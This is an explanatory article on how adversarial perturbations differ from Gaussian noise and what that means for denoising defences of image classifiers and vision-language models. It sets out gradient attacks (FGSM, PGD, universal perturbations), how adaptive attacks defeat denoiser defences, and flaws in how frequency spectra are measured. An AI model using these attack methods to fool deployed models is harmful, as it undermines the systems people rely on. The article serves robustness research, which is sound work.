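# How adversarial perturbations differ from Gaussian noise, and what that means for denoising defences

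## Adversarial perturbations, Gaussian noise, frequency and denoisers

An adversarial perturbation, usually written δ, is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, δ is a set of small amounts added to the pixel values, and it often looks like static when amplified for display. Denoisers are programs that estimate a clean image from a noisy one. Most learn from images with added Gaussian noise, which is drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution. Putting such a denoiser in front of the classifier is an obvious defence, and researchers have tried many versions with mixed results.

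Classifiers respond very differently to adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Two small networks failed on every image under adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 but made no errors on the training images under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

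Those networks are antiques, but the contrast is not. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 4/255 and computed perturbations that distort the features inside the model's image encoder. On questions about spatial relations, Gemma-4 fell from 53.26% to 37.74%, while Gaussian noise within the same limit left it at 53.02%. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 57.33% to 35.90%, against 57.28% under noise. (The comparison favours the noise a little. Its standard deviation was half the limit, so its overall size was about half that of a perturbation using the full limit on every pixel value.)

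Geometry predicts that the effects of adversarial and random changes differ by much more than a factor of two. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. When the changes are random, their contributions mostly cancel, the expected shift is zero, and a typical shift grows only with √n. The ratio between the two shifts therefore grows with √n, which is about 55 for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

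The estimate also holds well for real classifiers, although they are not linear. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that a change in a random direction must be roughly √n times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, provided that the boundary between classes is not too curved. The paper also tested the smallest adversarial perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, which the theory predicts is √(n/m) times longer than the smallest one overall. The average ratios measured in four networks were within about 10% of that prediction, even when m was a hundredth of n. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to Gaussian noise, including noise that is correlated between pixels.

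*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) derives the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. For a linear classifier with error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour images, a typical draw of noise with σ = 0.1 has length 5.54. If 1% of draws cause a mistake, the nearest mistake is only 0.23 away, more than twenty times closer. Most test images in the paper's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments came close to this relationship. A classifier can therefore be 99% accurate in heavy noise and still fail under a tiny computed change.

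That explains the weakness, but not whether a denoiser built for typical noise will also remove a perturbation in the rare harmful direction.

### The loss, its gradient and two attacks

A classifier turns an image x into a probability for each class. Its loss L(θ, x, y), where θ is the trained weights, measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct class y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. After training has adjusted θ to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, an attack changes x to raise the loss without changing θ.

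The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, is the guide for doing so. It has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues used only the sign of each entry, in what they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. On MNIST, one such step with ε = 0.25 raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

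Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π pulls the result back within the allowed distance of the original image. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss; it descends on the loss's negative.)

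A defence can look more robust against a one-step attack than against one with many steps. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images perturbed against it during training, a method known as adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, its robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 56.1% under one-step FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is the main empirical reason for trusting PGD as a test, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

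### How large is a small change?

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make, and it means little unless the norm used to measure that change is stated. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ is its largest absolute entry, so an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an ℓ2 budget limits the change to the image as a whole.

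One conversion is worth working through. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, hence 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. If every value changes by that full amount, the ℓ2 norm is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.43 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

This is the largest ℓ2 norm that a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 can have. A perturbation that changes a single value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.03. Conversely, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 2.3/255.

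Gaussian noise has no such budget, because its standard deviation σ sets the typical size of a value but no maximum. In high dimensions, though, nearly every draw has an ℓ2 norm close to σ√n. Noise with σ = 8/255 therefore has the same ℓ2 norm as the full ℓ∞ perturbation, about 1.74, but a larger ℓ∞ norm, because roughly a third of its values lie outside ±8/255.

Norms are also a crude proxy for what people notice or what real attackers can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledged this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defended norm limits because they make claims of robustness precise enough to refute. They argued that a defence that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although passing does not show that it would be safe there.

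### Frequency, amplitude and phase

Pixel values are one description of an image. The two-dimensional Fourier transform gives another, as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. For one colour channel of N × N pixels x(a, b), it is

F(u, v) = Σ x(a, b) · e^(−2πi(ua + vb)/N)

where the sum runs over all rows a and columns b. The pair (u, v) gives the number of cycles down and across the image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number with a size, called the amplitude, and an angle, called the phase.

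Vertical stripes illustrate amplitude and phase. Suppose the brightness of a 32×32 grey image varies smoothly between 0.3 and 0.7, completing four cycles from left to right. Its transform is zero except at (0, 0), which holds the average brightness, and at (0, 4) and (0, −4), which represent the stripes and each have amplitude 102.4. Doubling the contrast doubles that amplitude without changing the phase. Moving the stripes two pixels sideways, a quarter of their eight-pixel period, changes only the phase, by 90 degrees. Amplitude is therefore how much of a pattern the image contains, and phase is where the pattern's light and dark bands fall. In a photograph, edges appear where many patterns line up, so phase carries much of what makes an object recognisable.

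Low frequencies are broad variations, such as sky above ground, and high frequencies are fine ones, up to stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. The squared amplitudes, summed over all frequencies, equal the squared ℓ2 norm of the pixel values (the energy) times a constant. A frequency spectrum therefore shows how all the energy of an image or perturbation is divided among frequencies.

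Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Averaged over many photographs, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f with frequency f, so at sixteen cycles per image the amplitude is about 1/16 of its value at one cycle, and the energy is about 1/256. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found the same concentration at low frequencies in the average spectrum of the CIFAR-10 validation images (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019).

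Gaussian noise has the same expected squared amplitude, N²σ², at every frequency (u, v), because each value is independent of its neighbours. Its phases are random. The spectrum of a single draw is uneven, but the average over many draws is flat. With σ = 0.1 on the 32×32 grid, the typical amplitude is 3.2, so the grey stripes above, at 102.4, would stand out clearly from the noise.

Noise with a flat spectrum still has most of its energy at high frequencies, because a square grid contains far more high frequencies than low ones. The block running from −4 to 4 cycles in both directions holds 81 of the 1,024 entries, so it contains about 8% of the noise's energy. When Yin and colleagues described noise as high-frequency, they meant relative to natural images. How adversarial perturbations divide their energy between low and high frequencies has to be measured.

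### What a denoiser does

A denoiser is a function D that takes a corrupted image and returns an estimate of the clean one. To train a Gaussian denoiser, one takes a clean image x, adds noise η, and adjusts D to reduce the average pixel error, commonly the squared error

‖D(x + η) − x‖₂²

The two spectra above suggest that denoising can work because noise is strong in fine variation, where the image is weak. Even a plain blur helps by suppressing that variation. A trained network does better because it also learns what edges and textures look like. When the training loss is squared error, the ideal output is the average of all clean images that could have produced the input, weighted by how probable each one is under Gaussian noise.

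Two features of this objective matter for defence. First, the weighting assumes Gaussian noise, whatever disturbance the input contains. Second, pixel error does not account for the image's class, so a leftover error of a given size counts the same whether or not the classifier is sensitive to its direction.

As a defence, D sits between the input and the classifier f, so the system computes f(D(x)) and f can stay unchanged. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) put their denoisers before a ready-made ImageNet classifier, Inception V3. Their baseline was a pixel-guided denoiser, trained to minimise the sum of absolute pixel differences on adversarial images instead of images with Gaussian noise. In their better-performing network design, the denoiser estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input.

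### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

Attacks on a model f defended by a denoiser D can be oblivious or adaptive. An oblivious attack raises the loss of f(x + δ) without accounting for the denoiser, and the tester then passes x + δ through D. An adaptive attack raises the loss of f(D(x + δ)), the full defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the stated threat model, which is the set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers.

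The attack labels in older papers can be misleading. Liao and colleagues reported results against "white-box" attacks, a term that normally implies full knowledge of the system. Their attacks used full knowledge of the classifier but none of the denoiser, and they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. They also tested "black-box" perturbations, which were computed on a different classifier and also took no account of the denoiser. They considered defences against these more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practice.

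Carlini and colleagues argued that a test should assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence, because a designer cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. Security engineering has long made the same assumption. Fresh random numbers, like cryptographic keys, may stay secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for studying an attacker unaware of the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had included this "zero-knowledge" attacker alongside a "perfect-knowledge" one, but only to show that some defences failed even against the weakest opponent. Carlini and Wagner, who wrote that paper, later regretted not making this purpose explicit.

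The stricter view is more logical because robustness is a claim about every δ within the budget, and an oblivious attack tries only a few, chosen for a different system. If they fail, others may still succeed. Accuracy under an oblivious attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and possibly a very loose one. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtered transformations, reports 68.25% robust accuracy for the image model ViT-B/16 under non-adaptive PGD at 8/255, and labels this an upper bound that can overestimate security. Oblivious tests are still useful for studying mechanism, because they show what a denoiser does to a fixed perturbation.

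An adaptive test only attempts to find the worst case, so a weak one proves little. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences, almost all of which had come with some adaptive evaluation. Better-designed attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to substantially below the claimed figures, in most cases to about the level of a baseline model. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) still named non-rigorous evaluation as a frequent obstacle to progress on small perturbations.

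## Pixel values, direction and correlation with the image

The simplest way to compare the two disturbances is to count how often each amount of change occurs, regardless of where in the image it falls. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so its histogram has two spikes, at −ε and +ε. A few changes fall elsewhere because, for example, a pixel value close to pure white cannot rise by the full ε. Gaussian noise gives a bell curve, in which small changes are the most common.

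The distribution of PGD perturbation values is closer to FGSM's spikes than to a bell curve. With a budget ε of 8/255 and a step size of 1.6/255, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after five steps, and the projection Π holds it there. A value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth within the allowed range. Even if every sign were random, the values would eventually spread evenly from −ε to +ε, with no peak in the middle. The more consistent the signs are from step to step, the more values collect near the two limits.

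An attack that doesn't limit the change to any single pixel value can change most values very little and a few a lot, which gives the changes heavier tails than a bell curve. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, searched for the smallest changes that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. They measured the excess kurtosis of the pixel changes, which is zero for a bell curve, positive for heavier tails and −2, the lowest possible value, for two equal spikes. The average was 6.5 for OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, and 17.6 for a small convolutional network on MNIST.

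The histogram of an adversarial perturbation depends on the norm the attack uses, so there is no single adversarial histogram to compare with the Gaussian one. For a linear classifier, Fawzi and colleagues' exact solution for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is a multiple of the difference between two classes' weights, so its histogram has the same shape as the histogram of those differences. An ℓ∞ attack on the same classifier keeps only the signs of those differences.

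Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, looked for regularities in small patches of adversarial perturbations. They ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images at five ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, then cut 100 random patches from each of the 5,000 perturbations. Across the 500,000 patches, the mean and the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) were both close to zero, so upward and downward changes roughly balance even within a small area. Cha and colleagues inferred that a symmetric blur would average most of the perturbation away, and based a defence on this.

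The mean and skewness are weak evidence that a perturbation behaves like noise. FGSM's two-spike distribution also has zero mean and zero skewness when increases and decreases are equally common, and Tabacof and Valle's OverFeat perturbations had an average skewness of 0.0 despite their heavy tails. Neither statistic depends on how the values are arranged within the patch, and neither separates δ from −δ, although a small step along δ raises the loss and one along −δ lowers it. The near-zero mean also needs to be compared with the mean of a 5×5 patch of pure noise, which is itself close to zero because the average of 25 independent values has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single value.

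Matching the spread as well as the mean still does not make noise act like an attack. Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, paired each perturbation with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation and fed both to VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Layer by layer, they compared heatmaps of the image regions that drive the prediction. The adversarial perturbations shifted the heatmaps more than the matched noise did, and the noise did not easily change the predicted class. (The comparison favours the attack somewhat, because it found adversarial examples for only 48% of the images.)

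### Direction

Most of the difference in effect comes from direction, and a linear score shows how much. Take the linear score from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, written w·x for weights w and pixel values x, and let a classifier choose between two classes by whether the score exceeds a threshold. The sign perturbation ε·sign(w) shifts the score by

w · ε sign(w) = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Gaussian noise η with σ = ε shifts the score by w·η, a sum of independent normal terms whose standard deviation is

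√(Σ ε²wᵢ²) = ε‖w‖₂

The sign perturbation and a typical noise draw have the same length, ε√n, so the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ isolates the effect of direction. If the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, their average absolute value is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.80s. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 0.80ns and ‖w‖₂ about s√n, which gives

‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.80√n ≈ 0.80 × 55.4 ≈ 44

for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values.

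The ratio of √n, or 55, in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is the maximum, reached only when all weights are equal in size. At the other extreme, a classifier that uses a single pixel value has a ratio of 1, and the sign perturbation has almost no advantage over noise. For randomly oriented weights, the ratio approaches 0.80√n as n grows. Franceschi and colleagues proved that uniform noise must be larger than the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation by this same ratio, up to constants.

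A shift of 44 standard deviations is far larger than any that noise will produce. If an image's score lies ten noise standard deviations from the threshold, a noise draw has less than a one in 10²³ chance of changing the answer, while the sign perturbation can change it with less than a quarter of its budget. The sign perturbation lies about 37 degrees from w and has 64% of its energy along w. A typical noise draw lies about 89 degrees from w, with roughly 1/3,072 of its energy along w and the rest in directions that do not affect the score.

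Randomly shuffling the values of the sign perturbation leaves its histogram unchanged but pairs each change with an arbitrary weight. If positive and negative changes are equally common, the shift shrinks to about what noise would cause. In the linear model, the factor of 44 therefore comes entirely from which change is applied to which pixel value. A flat frequency spectrum would not rule out such matching either, because random-looking weights produce a random-looking δ.

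### From linear scores to real networks

Deep networks are not linear, so the √n rule that Fawzi and colleagues proved depends on how sharply the boundary between classes curves. They measure this curvature by the largest ball that can touch the boundary at a point while staying on one side of it. A large ball means a nearly flat boundary. For a single random direction, their theorem holds only if the curvature is below a very small limit, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In a plotted slice of one classifier's boundary, the curvature was low enough for the theorem to cover random subspaces with about a thousandth of the image's dimensions.

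The measurements come from subspaces with at least a hundredth of the dimensions, so extending them to a single noise draw relies on theory. The bounds for one direction are also unavoidably loose, because a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary, which makes the distance to the boundary along it much longer.

A perturbation does not have to look like static to change a classifier's prediction. In one demonstration, the perturbation could only combine the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, which left about one dimension in every 228. By the subspace rule, the smallest successful perturbation should then be about √228, or 15, times longer than with no restriction. The resulting perturbation was still too small to see, and it changed the predicted class.

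Gaussian noise and adversarial attacks are linked because both cause errors by pushing an image across the same boundary. Ford and colleagues treat a classifier's mistakes around an image as a region in the space of all possible images. The error rate in noise is the share of noisy copies of the image that land inside this region, and the adversarial distance is the shortest distance from the image to the region. Their formula relating the error rate to the distance is exact when the region's boundary is flat.

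For one ImageNet photograph in the paper, a typical draw of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 had a length of 31.4, and 0.1% of draws made the classifier label the image "miniature poodle". If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the photograph. PGD aimed at that class found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice through the photograph, the PGD error and an error caused by noise lay in one connected region. An attack that could target any wrong class needed a perturbation of length only 0.024.

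Ford and colleagues also give a bound for noisy rather than clean images that does not assume a flat boundary. If a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy versions of an image, with μ below one half, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality at least half of all the noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape can give a larger median distance to an error at the same error rate. The five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models they tested were already close to the limit, so moving errors much farther from noisy images would require a lower error rate in noise.

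If that is right, training against adversarial perturbations should also help against Gaussian noise, and vice versa. The evidence is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved robustness to both on CIFAR-10. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found a benefit in only one direction with ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. Training on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.12 from 41.1% to 49.0%. But an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 20.5% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary version. Some of that loss reflects its lower accuracy on clean images (60.5% against 75.2%). With the larger ResNet-152, the adversarially trained and ordinary versions had similar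 accuracy on noisy images, at 35.2% and 35.7%.

### Noise tuned to the classifier

Rusak and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the distribution of pixel values from that of their arrangement. They trained a small generator network to turn Gaussian draws into the noise that most confused ResNet-50 across ImageNet images. Because the generator processed each pixel on its own, it could reshape the distribution of values but could not coordinate neighbouring pixels or adapt to the image. To measure how strong the noise had to be, they scaled up a draw until the classifier made a mistake, then took the median ℓ2 norm over the test images.

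The median was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for the learned noise.

The linear model predicts the tie between Gaussian and uniform noise, because a score that adds up many small independent contributions follows a bell curve whatever the distribution of each contribution. The learned noise needs 2.4 times less length, so the distribution of values matters to a real network. But some of the gain may come from the generator coordinating the three colour values within a pixel, rather than from the distribution of values.

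Tabacof and Valle ran a test similar to shuffling a perturbation. They drew noise from the measured pixel values of each perturbation, which kept the heavy tails but destroyed the spatial arrangement. On ImageNet, this noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, while on MNIST the two behaved much more alike. They said the important next step was to study the role of spatial correlation.

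A perturbation's arrangement and its adaptation to the image add far more to its effect than the distribution of its pixel values does. Rusak and colleagues' image-specific attacks, at an ℓ2 norm of 0.12, cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%, which means they made it misclassify nearly half of the images it had classified correctly. The learned noise had a norm of 16.2, which is 135 times larger, and the Gaussian noise had a norm of 39.0, which is 325 times larger. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the √n rule predicts a factor of about 388, which is close to 325 given how rough the comparison is.

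Adding random noise is also a poor way to undo an adversarial perturbation. When Tabacof and Valle added Gaussian noise to adversarial images, it took considerably more noise than the original perturbation to move all of them out of the adversarial class, especially on ImageNet. Still, classification was much more stable around the clean images than around the adversarial ones.

### Correlation with the image

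Adversarial perturbations depend on the image, whereas Gaussian noise is independent of it. But "correlated with the image" can mean several things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Correlation with the image can mean correlation with the pixel values themselves, so that, for example, bright pixels tend to become darker. Some of this correlation arises because pixel values have a limited range, so a pure white pixel cannot get brighter and a pure black one cannot get darker. The same is true of noise once software clips the result to the valid range.

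Correlation with the image can also mean alignment with edges and objects. When most of an ℓ∞ attack's changes are close to ε, their sizes can vary little across the image, though their signs could still follow a contour. An attack that minimises total length can concentrate its changes on the object. Tan and colleagues write that perturbations usually appear in clusters, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly. Tabacof and Valle saw no obvious form in their perturbations, apart from a faint "erasing-and-rewriting" of the digits on MNIST. These are impressions from looking at pictures, and neither team computed a correlation with pixel values or edges, so the evidence on this point is weak.

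The perturbation depends on the image through the gradient ∇ₓL, which the attack computes at that image. But the perturbation may show no visible trace of the image. In the two-class linear model, the gradient points along w or −w for every image, so all images of one class get the same sign perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, and how much it changes has to be measured.

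An adversarial perturbation computed for one image loses much of its effect when added to others. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed perturbations for a randomly picked image and added them to the other images in ImageNet's validation set. On the network CaffeNet, these changed far fewer labels than a perturbation of comparable ℓ2 norm built to work on many images. However, *ROOM* (2022), a paper on attacks under time pressure, reports correlations between PGD perturbations for different images. On three datasets, perturbations aimed at the same target class were clearly more alike than those aimed at different classes.

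Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, examined what a perturbation does on its own. They fed an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two separately to the network VGG19, and recorded its scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They correlated the scores for the image and for the perturbation with the scores for the sum. To check the method, they also added pairs of photographs together. When the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of cases.

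For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the scores for the original image had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the noisy image, and the scores for the noise alone contributed little. The image also appeared to dominate when an image-specific PGD perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added instead. The scores for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image, yet the label changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its image.

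That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is too limited to establish it. The main analysis follows a single image. The label depends only on the highest score, so it can change when the top two classes swap places, even if the correlation over all 1,000 scores stays high. A network's response to a faint perturbation alone also may not predict the perturbation's effect when added to a photograph.

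### Universal perturbations

Adversarial perturbations do not have to depend entirely on the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found many that each work on most images. For each of six networks, they built a single perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. Adding it to all 50,000 validation images changed the predicted label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The perturbation built for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

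"Universal adversarial perturbations" proposes that one perturbation can change the labels of many images because the images share directions in which a small change crosses the classifier's decision boundary. The paper computed the smallest perturbation that reached the boundary for each validation image. Scaled to equal length, these vectors lay mostly in a small subspace, which random vectors would not do. A perturbation in a random direction within the 100 most important dimensions of that subspace, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, changed CaffeNet's label for 38% of new images. At the same norm, a random direction in the whole image space changed 10%, and a universal perturbation changed 85%.

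Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all dimensions of the image, so less than a thousandth of it falls into those 100. Training a denoiser on such noise therefore barely prepares it to remove disturbances concentrated where the classifier is weakest.

Patterns in the shared subspace can still differ from one another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five different patterns for GoogLeNet by reordering the training images. The similarity between any two was at most 0.1, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. A defence fitted to one of these patterns would not necessarily detect the others.

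Universal perturbations also behaved differently from image-specific ones in Zhang and colleagues' test. When they added a universal pattern for "sea lion" to an image, the scores for the combined input followed the pattern's scores and had almost no correlation with the image's. They interpret this as the pattern carrying the features while the image acts as noise.

A perturbation that works on every image has to be larger than one fitted to a single image. An ℓ2 norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale is about 7.8 on the 0–1 scale, which is half the norm of Rusak and colleagues' learned noise but 65 times that of their image-specific attacks. These ratios are rough because the networks and success rates differ, but they suggest that fitting a perturbation to one image reduces the norm it needs far more than finding a pattern that works on all images.

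## Measuring the frequency spectrum of perturbations against that of noise

Many denoising defences assume that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, but published measurements conflict. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of a normally trained CIFAR-10 model spread evenly over all frequencies, as Gaussian noise does. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that perturbations are "predominantly concentrated in high-frequency regions". *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) places them in the high part of the low-frequency band. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples Exploiting Frequency-Based Analysis* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2021) had already noted contradictory results.

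Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in spectra between datasets and models, but much of it comes from how researchers compute the spectrum. Several of the measures in use would give the same result for plain Gaussian noise.

### From a perturbation to a spectrum

To get a perturbation's spectrum, researchers subtract the clean image from the adversarial one and take the Fourier transform of each colour channel of the difference. They usually discard the phases and keep the amplitudes, or the squared amplitudes to measure energy. The spectrum of a single perturbation is ragged, so they average over many images, often only those on which the attack succeeded.

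Researchers then show the average spectrum as a map with the lowest frequencies in the centre, or as a curve. For a curve, they group the frequencies into rings by their distance from the centre, √(u² + v²), and plot the sum or average of the values in each ring. They may also divide each value by the image's own amplitude at that frequency, which gives the relative spectral change instead of the absolute one.

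For absolute changes, the baseline is the flat spectrum of Gaussian noise, which has a typical amplitude of about 1 on a 32×32 grid when σ = 8/255. A perturbation that moves every value by exactly 8/255 has the same total energy, so its squared amplitudes also average about 1 over the grid. The two amplitude spectra can therefore differ only in how that energy is distributed across frequencies, and any departure from a flat spectrum is a difference from noise.

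Relative changes have no such fixed baseline, because they also depend on the images. The comparison therefore needs a control, made by scaling Gaussian noise to the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation, adding it to the same images and repeating the calculation.

### Absolute spectra

Yin and colleagues measured the absolute change at each frequency. They ran PGD on every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and averaged the amplitudes of the perturbations over the images that the model then misclassified. The perturbations were spread about evenly across frequencies for the ordinarily trained model, but for the adversarially trained one they were concentrated at low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

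The paper nevertheless describes the ordinary model's perturbations as having "higher concentrations in the high frequency domain" relative to natural images. The two descriptions are compatible, since the paper also describes Gaussian noise as high-frequency relative to natural images.

The paper's own introduction omits this qualification when it calls these perturbations "more high-frequency in nature", and *MANI-Pure* cites the paper as evidence that perturbations often concentrate at high frequencies. The qualification matters for a defence because a filter that removes high frequencies would leave the low-frequency share of a flat perturbation untouched.

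The paper also has a spectrum for Gaussian noise, taken from a benchmark of common image corruptions, but not at the same norm as the perturbations. This matters little, because the noise spectrum is flat at any norm. A bigger limitation is that the evidence is a colour map without numbers, so readers could miss a gentle slope. The two averages may also cover rather different images, because PGD fails on many more images when the model is adversarially trained. Yin and colleagues warn that any such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

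Other absolute measurements point the same way. Tsuzuku and Sato, in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), had already called it a "common myth" that perturbations tend to be high-frequency. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, again found less high-frequency content in perturbations of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model than in those of an ordinary one. (They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so the maps cannot be used to compare amounts, and a nearly flat spectrum can look strongly patterned.)

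The frequencies that hold most of a perturbation's energy are also not necessarily the ones that cause its harm, so even a carefully normalised spectrum cannot replace a direct test of harm. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) ran such a test by filtering PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the perturbations still reduced accuracy significantly whether only their low frequencies or only their high frequencies were kept.

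### Percentages rise with frequency even for noise

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, measured relative change. They took 512 ImageNet images and attacked several networks, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. At each frequency they computed

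(|F_adv(u, v)| − |F(u, v)|) / |F(u, v)|

where F is the transform of the clean image and F_adv that of the adversarial one, and averaged its absolute value over the images. They also averaged the absolute change in phase. Both kinds of damage rose more or less steadily with frequency. From this they concluded that low frequencies survive an attack largely intact, and they built a defence, FreqPure, that preserves them.

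A small calculation, which is not in any of these papers, shows how little the rise reveals about the perturbation. Suppose an image has amplitudes of 100, 10 and 2 at a low, a middle and a high frequency, and a disturbance has an amplitude of 1 at all three. The disturbance is perfectly flat, and its size is realistic, since it matches Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. Here is what four different measures give for it:

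| Image amplitude | Relative change, in phase | Typical phase error | Rise in combined amplitude | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.4° | 0.005% | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.1° | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 50% | 22.5° | 12% | 0.894 |

The relative change rises fiftyfold even though the disturbance stays the same size. These percentages assume the disturbance is in phase with the image. If its phase is random, the average absolute change is about 0.64%, 6.4% and 32%, which is still a fiftyfold rise. White Gaussian noise would therefore produce the kind of rising curve that Pei and colleagues found for attacks.

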